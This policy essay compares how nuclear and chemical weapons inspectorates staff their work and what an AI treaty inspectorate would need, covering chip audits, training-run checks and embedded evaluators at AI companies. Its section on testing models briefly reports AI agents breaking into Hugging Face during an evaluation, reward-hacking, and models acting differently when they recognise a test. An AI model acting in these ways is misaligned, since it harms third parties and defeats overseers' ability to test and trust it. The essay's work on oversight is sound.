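An inspectorate can limit the damage by ensuring that people of many nationalities know each important site. If twelve inspectors know an enrichment plant well, refusing one nationality removes four of them when they come equally from three states, but only one when they come from twelve. An inspectorate can also publish how often each state refuses inspectors, and its governing board can treat a refusal clearly aimed at experienced inspectors as a failure to cooperate.

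### Safeguards that work under any contract

Mixed teams help in the field as well. UNMOVIC's staff came from about 60 countries at its peak, and according to its history, Iraq therefore could not accuse every team of pursuing a hidden agenda. Inspectors from countries that had never had such weapons also brought different views that could correct their colleagues' judgements. A team gets most of this benefit if two people with different nationalities and former employers check each important measurement. But every added nationality creates another route by which secrets could reach a government, so a mixed team still has to limit who sees what.

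Controlling equipment is as important as choosing people. UNMOVIC bought most of its own instruments and satellite images, and only its chairman and one small office could receive intelligence from governments. If the reports about the cameras are correct, UNSCOM would have been safer having its own staff inspect every device that a government supplied, including those UNSCOM had asked for.

Some assignments are best ruled out in advance. The test-ban treaty keeps citizens of the inspected and requesting states off an inspection team, and the IAEA limits what cost-free experts may decide and see. An inspectorate could also bar people from inspecting a former employer, or that employer's closest rival, for several years. In a small field this might exclude the only person who understands a certain kind of plant, but that person could still brief the team beforehand while someone else wrote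 the findings.

These bars work only if the organisation knows about an inspector's connections. A useful declaration would cover past employers, investments, close relatives' jobs, any right to return to an employer, any pension that depends on a government, and any talks about a future post. Inspectors would have to update it when something changed, because a job offer can arrive during an investigation. An inspector discussing a job with a government or company could then move to other cases until the talks ended. Declarations depend on honesty, but they make concealment a disciplinary offence and protect honest inspectors from later suspicion.

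Limits on later jobs are harder to design. In 1997 the UN barred gratis personnel from taking posts in its Secretariat for six months after their loans ended, so that a government could not use a free loan to get its candidate a permanent post. But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia soon wanted to hire gratis investigators and lawyers who knew its cases, and the Secretary-General approved exceptions for 17 of them. Twelve had accepted jobs by November 1998.

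An inspectorate worried about influence from home would need the opposite rule, a waiting period before former inspectors could work for a government or company with an interest in their cases. It would have to pay them during that period, or good candidates would not apply. With 100 posts and a seven-year limit, six months' pay for everyone who leaves would cost about seven extra salaries a year. The rule could not apply to secondees, because they have to return to the lender. The organisation could ask the lender to keep them away from work on the states they had inspected for a year or two, but it could not check whether the lender did.

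## Keeping inspectors' technical skills up to date

A loyal and impartial inspector can still miss something because the technology has changed since they last worked with it. Inspectors get better at inspecting over the years, but they also get further from current practice.

### Technical knowledge and inspecting skill

Inspectors need to understand a technology and know how to inspect it. Experts' technical knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave a laboratory or plant, while their inspection skills develop mostly on the job. Those skills include checking records against what is on the site, noticing evasive answers and writing findings that will stand up to hostile scrutiny.

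A simple model shows how this affects the best length of stay. Suppose an inspector closes half the remaining gap to full inspecting skill every two years, and technical knowledge loses half its value every ten years in a slow-moving field and every two years in a fast one. If this half-life is h years and the inspector stays T years, average technical knowledge over the stay is h/(T ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h)). The table compares three lengths of stay.

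| Length of stay | Average inspecting skill | Average technical knowledge, slow field | Average technical knowledge, fast field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 28% | 93% | 72% |
| 7 years | 62% | 79% | 38% |
| 10 years | 72% | 72% | 28% |

In the slow field, an inspector who stays seven years instead of two gains 34 points of inspecting skill and loses only 14 points of technical knowledge. In the fast field, the inspector gains the same 34 points of skill but loses 34 points of knowledge. These rates are assumptions, and real knowledge goes out of date unevenly, since software for analysing measurements changes but the physics of uranium does not. But under any similar assumptions, the case for long service weakens as the field changes faster, unless the inspectorate can keep its inspectors' knowledge up to date.

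### Replacing staff, and the OPCW after the stockpiles

A tenure limit renews an organisation's technical knowledge by replacing its inspectors. It also lets the organisation change its mix of specialists as posts fall vacant. The OPCW had an unusually good opportunity to do so in 2023. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile of chemical weapons that July, and 35 OPCW inspectors reached their seven-year limit during the year.

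Governments had long debated what the OPCW should do once it had almost finished verifying disarmament. *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017) asked whether it could then shrink or should turn to other problems. Many other problems have since arisen. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes Syria as the organisation's most complex and resource-intensive task. Inspectors there have to find out what a former government hid, whereas those who monitored destruction followed a declared stock of weapons through a plant built to destroy it.

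The OPCW's work in Syria calls for interviewing, document analysis and careful handling of evidence, and has more in common with a criminal investigation than with checking a stockpile. By March 2026 the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 issues it had raised about Syria's declarations. More than 100 places may have played a part in the chemical weapons programme, and OPCW teams had visited 20 of them in the previous year. They had also interviewed former weapons experts and received 34 boxes of documents with more than 50,000 pages. In January 2026 a team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but Syrian officials said the cylinders had left the base five weeks earlier and had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard.

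The OPCW also needs to know more about toxins. In February 2026 five European governments told it they had concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine. This toxin comes from a South American frog, but chemists can also make it in a laboratory. The Director-General replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin.

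The OPCW continues to make routine visits to industry, with 200 carried out in 2025 and 241 planned for 2027. Of the 2025 visits, 130 were to plants outside the three categories that make or handle the chemicals on the treaty's lists. Inspectors at these plants need to understand how a modern chemical plant works and what else it could produce.

The OPCW also needs its older skills. At the end of January 2026, about 25,000 of the 174,417 declared chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned in China had yet to be destroyed. Inspectors also visited sites with old chemical weapons in Belgium, France, Germany and the United States. When the OPCW advertised for former inspectors in 2023, it still wanted munitions specialists, preferably with experience in bomb disposal and chemical munitions design.

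Replacing inspectors to keep skills up to date works badly for chemical munitions specialists. An inspectorate can recruit an up-to-date production technologist because industry keeps training them, but the people who handled the chemical weapons stockpiles are retiring and few others have a reason to learn about the munitions. The OPCW is becoming one of the main places where anyone can still acquire this knowledge, yet its seven-year tenure limit makes the people who have it leave. For these specialists, long service protects technical knowledge as well as inspecting skill. The same limit applies to data analysts, whose knowledge may be out of date in three years.

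Replacing inspectors is also slow. IAEA recruits wait a long time between the job advertisement and their first inspection. Most presumably keep working in their old jobs for much of that time, but not during the six-month course. In a field where knowledge has a two-year half-life, about 16% of what they know would go out of date during the course.

### Borrowing specialists for a gap

An inspectorate can, in principle, fill a skills gap faster by borrowing someone who already has the skill. The IAEA has done this repeatedly in satellite imagery. Its analysts once relied mainly on ordinary photographs but can now use other kinds of image. Synthetic aperture radar works at night and through cloud. Hyperspectral sensors divide light into many narrow bands, which can help identify the materials on a site. Thermal images show where a plant gives off heat, and so whether it may be running.

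The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a plan addressed mainly to donor states, referred to a "sensor revolution". It asked for state-funded experts who could process radar and hyperspectral data, and one with a background in data science and AI. Borrowing experts suited the early stage of this work, when the agency could not yet know which sensors would be most useful.

New types of nuclear facility create similar gaps. At an ordinary power reactor, inspectors can count fuel assemblies and check their serial numbers. Some advanced reactors use liquid fuel or thousands of small pebbles. Inspectors cannot simply count these, so they need to monitor how material moves through the plant. In January 2026 the IAEA was seeking outside help with these reactors and with reactors on ships and floating platforms.

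The agency's needs also change quickly. In 2022 the IAEA named 15 top priorities for outside support. Only five of them, some in different words, were among the 17 it named in 2026. Small modular reactors were not a top priority in 2022 but were one in the update by the IAEA (2024). A priority can drop off the list because the agency has met the need or because something else has become more urgent. In either case, the agency can match a changing list more easily with people on two-year loans than with staff who may stay for seven years or more.

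But many gaps turn out to be permanent. The AI expert in the 2022 plan was meant partly "to sustain current capabilities", which is continuing work. The plan also called for a state-funded person to manage Jira, a common task-tracking program. Brookhaven National Laboratory similarly lists database support among the likely tasks of state-funded junior officers.

These requests stem more from a shortage of money than from a need for rare skills. The Department of Safeguards had €69.1 million of unfunded work for 2022 and 2023, up from €45.7 million four years earlier. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* allowed no nominal growth, despite increasing demand for the agency's services. When the regular budget cannot pay for a permanent need, the IAEA has to borrow one person after another to meet it.

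Borrowing experts can be slow as well. In late 2026, the US list of state-funded IAEA posts showed that the agency was preparing an offer for an AI engineer. The request had a 2025 number, so the search had probably taken most of a year or longer. AI practice can change within months, so the job may have changed by the time the engineer arrives.

According to the IAEA notice, this engineer will build tools that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to help the agency search and analyse information. The tools will run on the agency's own computers, so its staff will have to maintain them after the engineer leaves. Unless a staff member works alongside the engineer from the start, the agency will probably have to ask a donor for another engineer.

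### Experts who keep practising elsewhere

The CTBTO's roster avoids some of these problems because its members stay in their ordinary jobs. Inspectorates also draw on practising experts by sending material to outside laboratories. When an OPCW team takes samples in Syria, designated laboratories analyse them, and the IAEA has a similar network for nuclear material and environmental samples. The laboratories' chemists use their instruments all year, so the inspectors who collect samples can leave the latest analytical methods to them, and the chemists don't need to be able to negotiate access.

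This division of labour works well when an inspector can seal the evidence in a container and send it away, but less well when an expert has to watch a process or the inspected state will not let the material leave. The inspector must also know enough to sample the right pipe, because a laboratory cannot correct for a sample taken from the wrong one. And the organisation has to check the quality of work it does not do itself. In 2026 the IAEA's top priorities included quality control across its laboratories, replacing their critical instruments and approving new ones.

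Outside experts can advise as well as analyse. In December 2024 the OPCW's Director-General set up a temporary group on AI under its Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists. By March 2026 the group had produced a report on subjects such as automated laboratories and predicting the properties of molecules, but the board had not yet formally adopted it. Fifteen months is reasonable for advice on what AI might mean for chemical weapons, but far too long for an inspector who has found an unfamiliar system and needs to know what it does. The OPCW was also planning a workshop on drones with outside experts, and a short meeting like this may be a better model for urgent questions.

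### Retraining staff and sending them back to practise

Retraining keeps an inspector's experience inside the organisation. In roughly the five months before March 2026, 53 OPCW inspectors took at least one course. Together they spent 984 days in training, an average of more than 18 days each, or about one working day in six. The OPCW also uses virtual reality to train inspectors, and in 2025 it introduced an AI-supported system that searches scientific papers, patents and news for technology it may need to learn about.

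In its satellite-imagery plan, the IAEA asked for machine-learning courses, particularly for analysts who understood nuclear sites but were not AI specialists. It also wanted the analysts to visit mines, enrichment plants and reactors, because someone who has walked around a plant is more likely to recognise one in a satellite image. By 2026 the agency had made it a top priority to improve staff knowledge of information technology, including AI. This was not on its 2022 list of priorities.

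A course can teach an inspector what a new method does and which questions to ask about it, but it is less likely to teach what practitioners learn from daily use, such as how the method usually fails or which shortcuts people take under pressure. Tenure limits also make retraining less worthwhile. If an inspector takes a three-month course five years into a seven-year term, the organisation benefits from it for less than two years.

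An inspectorate could instead send inspectors back to work in a laboratory or company, perhaps for six months after every three years of inspecting. If each placement brought their technical knowledge fully up to date, and that knowledge had a two-year half-life, it would average 62% of its full level while they were inspecting, compared with 38% over an unbroken seven-year stay. They would also keep the inspecting skill they had built up. To have 100 inspectors at work, the organisation would need about 117 on its staff, because the others would be on placements.

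Placements would raise other difficulties besides the 17 extra posts. A company might be reluctant to show its newest work to someone who would soon return to inspecting, and the inspector might return too friendly towards the company. Some inspectors would receive a job offer and not come back. A university or public laboratory would be a safer host, but only if its equipment and methods were close to those inspectors meet in the field. The organisation would also have to decide whether the time away counted towards the tenure limit. If it did, a placement near the end of an inspector's term would mainly prepare them for their next job.

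### What an inspectorate can pay

All these methods depend partly on pay. In 2026 the IAEA wanted to attract recruits from sectors with no traditional link to safeguards, such as technology, and those recruits will compare its salaries with what they already earn.

The IAEA pays professional staff a tax-free salary, a post adjustment that reflects the cost of living where they work, and various allowances, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Employment Opportunities for U.S. Citizens at the International Atomic Energy Agency*. The OPCW has a similar system. In its 2023 notice for former inspectors at grade P-3 in The Hague, it estimated total pay at $8,228 a month, or about $98,700 a year. Applicants with an advanced degree needed at least seven years' relevant experience.

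A much less experienced engineer could earn three quarters as much in Vienna. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Associate NDA Systems Engineer JPO at the IAEA* (2023) offered a tax-free salary starting at about $74,000, plus a rent subsidy and paid relocation, to someone with a first degree and two years' experience. The two figures may not include the same items, but they suggest that pay rises slowly with experience. Grades P-4 and P-5 pay more, but these organisations grade a post by its responsibilities, not by what a company would pay the person who fills it.

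This is good money for many chemists and nuclear engineers. If income tax would otherwise take a third of a salary, $98,700 tax-free is worth about $148,000 before tax. But an engineer earning $300,000 at an AI company would keep $200,000 after tax at the same rate, about twice the P-3 figure. The leading AI companies pay many of their researchers considerably more than $300,000, often partly in shares, so the gap is wider for the most sought-after people.

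Consultancy does not close the pay gap. The IAEA's *Consultant* notice, for advice on AI in nuclear data services, offers at most €325 a day. Someone who worked 220 days a year at that rate would earn €71,500 and have to pay for their own health cover and pension.

Low pay affects who applies as well as how many. Some excellent people will accept less because they care about the work or want to live in Vienna. But experts whose skills companies no longer want give up less income by applying than those whose skills are in demand, so an inspectorate looking for current knowledge may attract people whose knowledge is already becoming outdated. Successful retraining can make inspectors harder to keep, because they become more valuable to other employers while the inspectorate's pay stays the same.

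A secondee who keeps a home salary avoids the pay gap, but state funding for a post does not by itself close it. The IAEA advertised its state-funded AI engineer's job at P-3, so the engineer will presumably earn about as much as other P-3 staff. An expert whom the donor pays directly can earn more but cannot see the IAEA's confidential safeguards information, and CTBTO staff may not take government pay. So at these two bodies, the people who can keep a high home salary are mostly people who cannot do the most sensitive work.

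An inspectorate that relaxed these rules would create a different problem, unequal pay for the same work. A directly hired analyst might earn $98,700 while one on loan earned $200,000 for the same job. The lower-paid analyst may well be the more experienced inspector and may also have to train the other. Some direct hires would resent this, and the best might resign and try to return on loan from a better-paying employer.

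A high home salary also gives the lender more influence over the secondee. An inspectorate can reserve the right to hire a secondee permanently without the lender's consent, but few people will accept the job if it means losing half their income. The problem is worse if the lender is a company and the secondee still owns shares in it, because a damaging finding could reduce the secondee's wealth.

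The inspectorate could instead pay specialists with scarce skills a temporary supplement from a fund that many states contribute to. Colleagues would still earn different amounts, but no single government or company would pay the difference. To bring a P-3 salary up to $200,000 after tax, the fund would need about $101,000 a year for each specialist, or roughly $1 million for ten. This would be a small sum for states that thought the inspections important, but the same states have just frozen the IAEA's budget.

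## What AI inspections would demand, and how AI supervisors find experts now

No treaty inspectorate for AI exists, so its staffing needs must be inferred from the work it would probably do. An AI treaty might limit the computing power used to train a model, or require safety tests during training. Inspectors checking compliance with either rule would visit data centres and eventually examine the code and the models.

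### What inspectors would do

At a data centre, inspectors would count the specialised computing chips and compare their serial numbers with the owner's declaration and the manufacturer's sales records. They wouldn't have to check every chip. If a site declared 100,000 chips and the owner had secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors who checked 299 positions at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95). This works only if inspectors can choose the positions themselves and can recognise relabelled chips.

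Counting declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones in a locked hall, so inspectors would also examine the power supply. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts. A site that steadily draws 180 megawatts has enough power for another 20,000 chips. Inspectors would also examine the network layout, because training a large model across thousands of chips requires very fast links between them. Heavy cabling between two halls suggests that the owner can use both for a single training run.

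To check a declared training run, inspectors would compare the site's logs with the developer's account. The computation used is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed the software achieves, times the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 10²⁵ operations. If the developer declared a run half that size, the inspectors would need an explanation for the rest.

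Developers can falsify logs, however. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a stronger test, in which the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors choose one copy, rerun the training from there to the next saved copy using the declared data, and check whether the result nearly matches that next copy.

Reviewing the training code would show inspectors what the developer is teaching the model to do. For example, many developers reward a model for completing tasks, and a badly designed reward can teach it to cheat.

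Inspectors would also test the model's behaviour, and the timing of these tests matters. Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on how models behave when they know they are being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so testers have to design tests it doesn't recognise or look for evidence in its ordinary use.

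AI inspections may involve too much evidence for people to read, and inspectors will need to know when to distrust the AI tools they use to analyse it. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, with six days on site in total. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

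| Task | Secrets the inspector would see | How quickly the knowledge ages |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and identifying chips | How much computing power the owner has, and who supplied it | Over several years, as new chips arrive |
| Checking power and network layout | The site's capacity, and weak points that a saboteur could use | Slowly for power, faster for networks |
| Comparing logs with a declared run | The size and timing of unreleased models; in a repeat test, the model and its data | Within a year or two |
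| Reviewing training code | The methods that give a developer its lead | Within months |
| Testing a model | Abilities the public doesn't know about, and ways around the safeguards | Within months |

The rates in the last column are rough estimates. But someone who can read a wiring diagram will still be useful in five years, while someone who knows the best way to test this year's models probably won't be.

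Recent figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how fast AI is advancing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, spent 11 weeks studying the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November 2026 report estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic also finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

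Researchers' working methods are also changing. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with a previous model a few months earlier. People may well exaggerate in such informal polls, but a code reviewer who left the company in the spring would still have missed a large change in how their former colleagues work.

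Suppose a code reviewer's knowledge loses half its value every year. By the formula used earlier for fields that change more slowly, it would average 54% of its full value over a two-year stay and 20% over seven years, so even a two-year loan would be long.

### Few experts, and secrets that fit in a notebook

Experts in advanced AI work mainly for companies, and mainly in the United States and China. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. Companies produced nearly 90% of that year's notable models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, found that about 75% of the computing power in its data set was in the United States and 15% in China. Companies' share of that computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. These figures don't count experts,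 but most people who know how to train the largest models learned to do so where the computing power is located.

Nuclear experts on loan usually come from a state, because governments run many of the laboratories where nuclear inspectors train. An AI expert on loan might instead come from a competitor of the company under inspection. That competitor could have as much reason as any government to ask its employee what they saw, and an employee who owned shares in it would also profit if the inspected company did badly.

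The concentration in two countries would complicate any rule on nationality. If an AI treaty copied the test-ban treaty's rule and the United States requested an inspection in China, the team could not include citizens of either country, which together held about 90% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data. It could still include a French or Indian citizen who had spent ten years at an American AI company. That inspector would add expertise and comply with the rule but would not satisfy China, so an AI treaty would need a rule about employers as well as nationality.

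Nuclear and chemical inspectors see commercial secrets too, but someone who learns how an enrichment plant works still needs materials, specialised equipment and years of construction to copy it. An AI inspector could remember a better training method and use it in a new job the following month, if the new employer had enough chips. The same method might help a company sell a better product or help a government break into an enemy's computers.

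Anthropic treated its methods as this sensitive when METR published its findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, in cuts "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would make the risks worse by showing others how to go faster. His statement is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

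He has a point, although the argument also suits a company with rivals. An international inspectorate would have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it would have to convince member states that a finding was sound without showing them evidence that some of them would like to use.

Evaluators have some ways to protect secrets internally. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone present knows which model they mean. For each evaluation, it also makes a separate copy of its software that only the people on that project can open. These practices guard against accidents and limit what an intruder could steal, but they don't stop evaluators from taking what they remember to a new job.

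### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to a public inspectorate for advanced AI, although it enforces EU law rather than a verification treaty. It supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, under the EU's AI Act. The Commission's powers to enforce those rules took effect in August 2026. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff. They included lawyers, economists and administrators, so the number who could examine a model was much smaller.

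The office hires many of its specialists as temporary or contract staff. The Commission selects and pays them, and EU staff rules normally limit these contracts to six years in total, a year less than the OPCW's limit. These staff may not take instructions from any government or outside organisation. They must generally tell the Commission about any job they take within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests.

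The Commission also uses seconded national experts. Under its 2008 rules, the home employer keeps paying the expert's salary and the Commission adds an allowance for living abroad. A secondment initially lasts between six months and two years, and normally no more than four years in total. The expert must serve only the Commission's interests and may not take instructions from home. The expert also can't commit the Commission to anything alone, much like cost-free experts at the IAEA.

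The employer that lends an expert is normally a public administration. A non-profit university or research institute may also qualify, but an AI company does not. This rule keeps the companies that the office supervises from placing their employees inside it, but it also excludes many of the people with the most recent experience from secondment. Former company employees can apply for the staff posts if they will accept the pay.

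The AI Act provides extra expertise through a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission planned for 60 members on renewable two-year terms. They keep their ordinary jobs, so the panel is a kind of roster. Members must be independent of every AI provider and publish a declaration of their interests. They can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose serious risks across the EU, and national authorities can ask them for help.

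Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when the company's documents are insufficient or to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to do the work. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. The company doesn't choose the evaluators and can't legally end the evaluation by withdrawing its cooperation.

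Requiring independence from every provider goes further than the rules for international inspectors, who may come straight from a national nuclear industry. The requirement suits a field in which any company can be a competitor. But it leaves the Commission to choose mainly from universities, research institutes and the small number of specialist evaluators. One of these evaluators, METR, has a contract to advise the AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR says that the contract provides a small part of its income and that the UK government's AI Security Institute is among its donors.

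METR, whose website names 25 technical staff, advises the EU's supervisor, takes money from a British government body and evaluates the leading American companies. None of this is improper, but supervisors who all rely on METR's methods could miss the same problems.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that includes working with outside auditors.

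Anthropic's scheme began first. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team this kind of access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but may not veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

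METR employs and pays these six people. It is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept extensive free use of the companies' models, which would be expensive to replace. The six are equal in number to almost a quarter of METR's listed technical staff, so it could not put a team that size into many companies at once.

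Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is creating three levels of access, and METR is on the highest. Evaluators on the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is on that level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

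Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they do other significant business with. Anthropic's own criteria also call for financial independence. A firm of Accenture's size may not depend on any one customer, but Faculty's staff will know that a harsh report could embarrass their parent company's partner.

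OpenAI announced its programme with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the groups may see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Apollo plans to place six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

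*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff were to begin a six-week pilot in early December. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, workspace and devices. OpenAI must approve each person and may screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

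The approval of individuals resembles designation, though Transluce has no outside body like the IAEA's Board of Governors to turn to. If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of management but part of the same organisation. Another difficulty is that Transluce's evaluators will work on devices supplied by OpenAI, the company they are evaluating, whereas UNSCOM's trouble came partly from equipment supplied by a third party.

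Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, yet Apollo argues that some of the most serious risks arise while a company is using a model that the public doesn't know exists. The safety committee, which has a duty to act on the findings, will receive the full report, but other companies and governments will have to trust the committee's account of it.

Critics said that OpenAI was offering much less than Altman had promised. No evaluator can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak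 with other employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also stop Apollo from publishing an employee's evidence of a serious problem if the company didn't confirm it and no documents proved it.

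Goodfire's role looks more like a consultant's. Its researchers will study what happens inside models during training, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own research staff. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an evaluator has a conflict of interest if the company it inspects might one day buy it.

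By late November, METR's team at Anthropic had started, OpenAI had signed agreements, and Transluce's pilot was days away. Most of these evaluators keep their own employers, who can dismiss them, but the AI companies can end their access.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers the last point fatal, because Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority whenever it liked. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An inspectorate in a small field would find such ties hard to avoid, but it could at least keep staff off inspections that involve their friends or former flatmates, as accounting firms do.

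The comparison with bank supervisors fails on authority, since a bank can't tell its government supervisor to leave. But METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration, which came from a separate project, shows that evaluators without legal powers can publish conclusions that are awkward for the company. The report appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and two months after its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. Dismissing METR then would have attracted much attention. Such publicity restrains a company that wants the public's trust, but it would do much less to restrain a government that had decided to break a treaty.

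### What the treaty proposals leave open

Published proposals for AI agreements cover chips in much more detail than inspectors' contracts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the race to build AI more capable than humans, published a full draft agreement in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, along with research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example would pass that limit in about three days.

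The draft relies on tracking chips and checking how their owners use them, so it would need many skilled inspectors. It gives far less attention to whether states could lend these inspectors, how long they could serve and where they could work afterwards.

Research papers on verification also concentrate on the technical problem. Shavit explains how a verifier could check a training run but not who should employ the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, assesses six approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistle-blowers. Whistle-blower programmes use a company's employees as sources of evidence, which is useful, but someone from outside must still interview them and judge whether they are right.

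Monitoring devices might reduce the number of visits and keep inspectors from seeing secrets. Staffing would still matter, because engineers would have to design the devices, install them and check them for tampering. If those engineers were on loan from one of the two leading AI powers, the other would suspect that the devices had a hidden function, and could cite the cameras in Iraq as a precedent.

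If it succeeded, MIRI's proposal would also change the supply of experts. A ban on frontier research would slow the field, so inspectors' knowledge would stay current for longer, and it would put many researchers out of work just as the inspectorate was hiring. But a roster would work less well, because none of its members could legally hold the most relevant job, frontier research. After some years, the inspectorate might be one of the few places where people still knew how to train a very large model, much as the OPCW is becoming one of the few places with expertise in chemical munitions. States would then have to decide how many people they wanted to have that knowledge.

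## Which arrangement suits which AI inspection job

An AI inspectorate could employ people on different terms for different jobs. The jobs would differ in how much authority they carried, how much secret information they gave access to and how quickly the knowledge they required went out of date. Any match between jobs and contracts is inferred from the record of older verification bodies and the practice of today's AI supervisors, and a treaty with different aims could call for a different match.

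An inspectorate could realistically use direct hires, experts paid for by states, secondees from AI companies, and a roster.

| | Loyalty | Impartiality | Skills currency | Knowledge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Strongest, but weaker near the end of the last contract | Good, unless the person came from the inspected company or a rival | Fades, fastest for training methods | Low if service is long |
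| State-funded expert | At risk, because the donor can stop paying | Open to doubt when the donor has a stake in the result | Good on arrival | High with two-year terms |
| Company secondee | At risk, because the employer wants its rivals' methods | Weakest, especially if the person owns shares | Best | High, and a competitor may gain what the inspectorate loses |
| Roster member | Divided between the inspectorate and the usual employer | Depends on the employer | Good in the technology, weak in inspecting | Moderate, since members can stay for years but seldom inspect |

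### Leading inspections and signing findings

The leader of an inspection directs the team and decides what goes in the report. Loyalty and impartiality matter most in this job, because the leader may have to accuse a powerful state of breaking a treaty. Leaders also need judgement, which takes years of inspecting to acquire. Direct hires on terms of about ten years are the best choice.

If a state-funded expert led the inspection and signed the finding, the accused state could dismiss it by pointing out who paid the expert. A company secondee would be judging a competitor. A roster member might avoid both problems but would perhaps lead one inspection in five years and have little chance to improve. All three would probably know the technology better than a long-serving official, but the rest of the team can give a leader technical advice.

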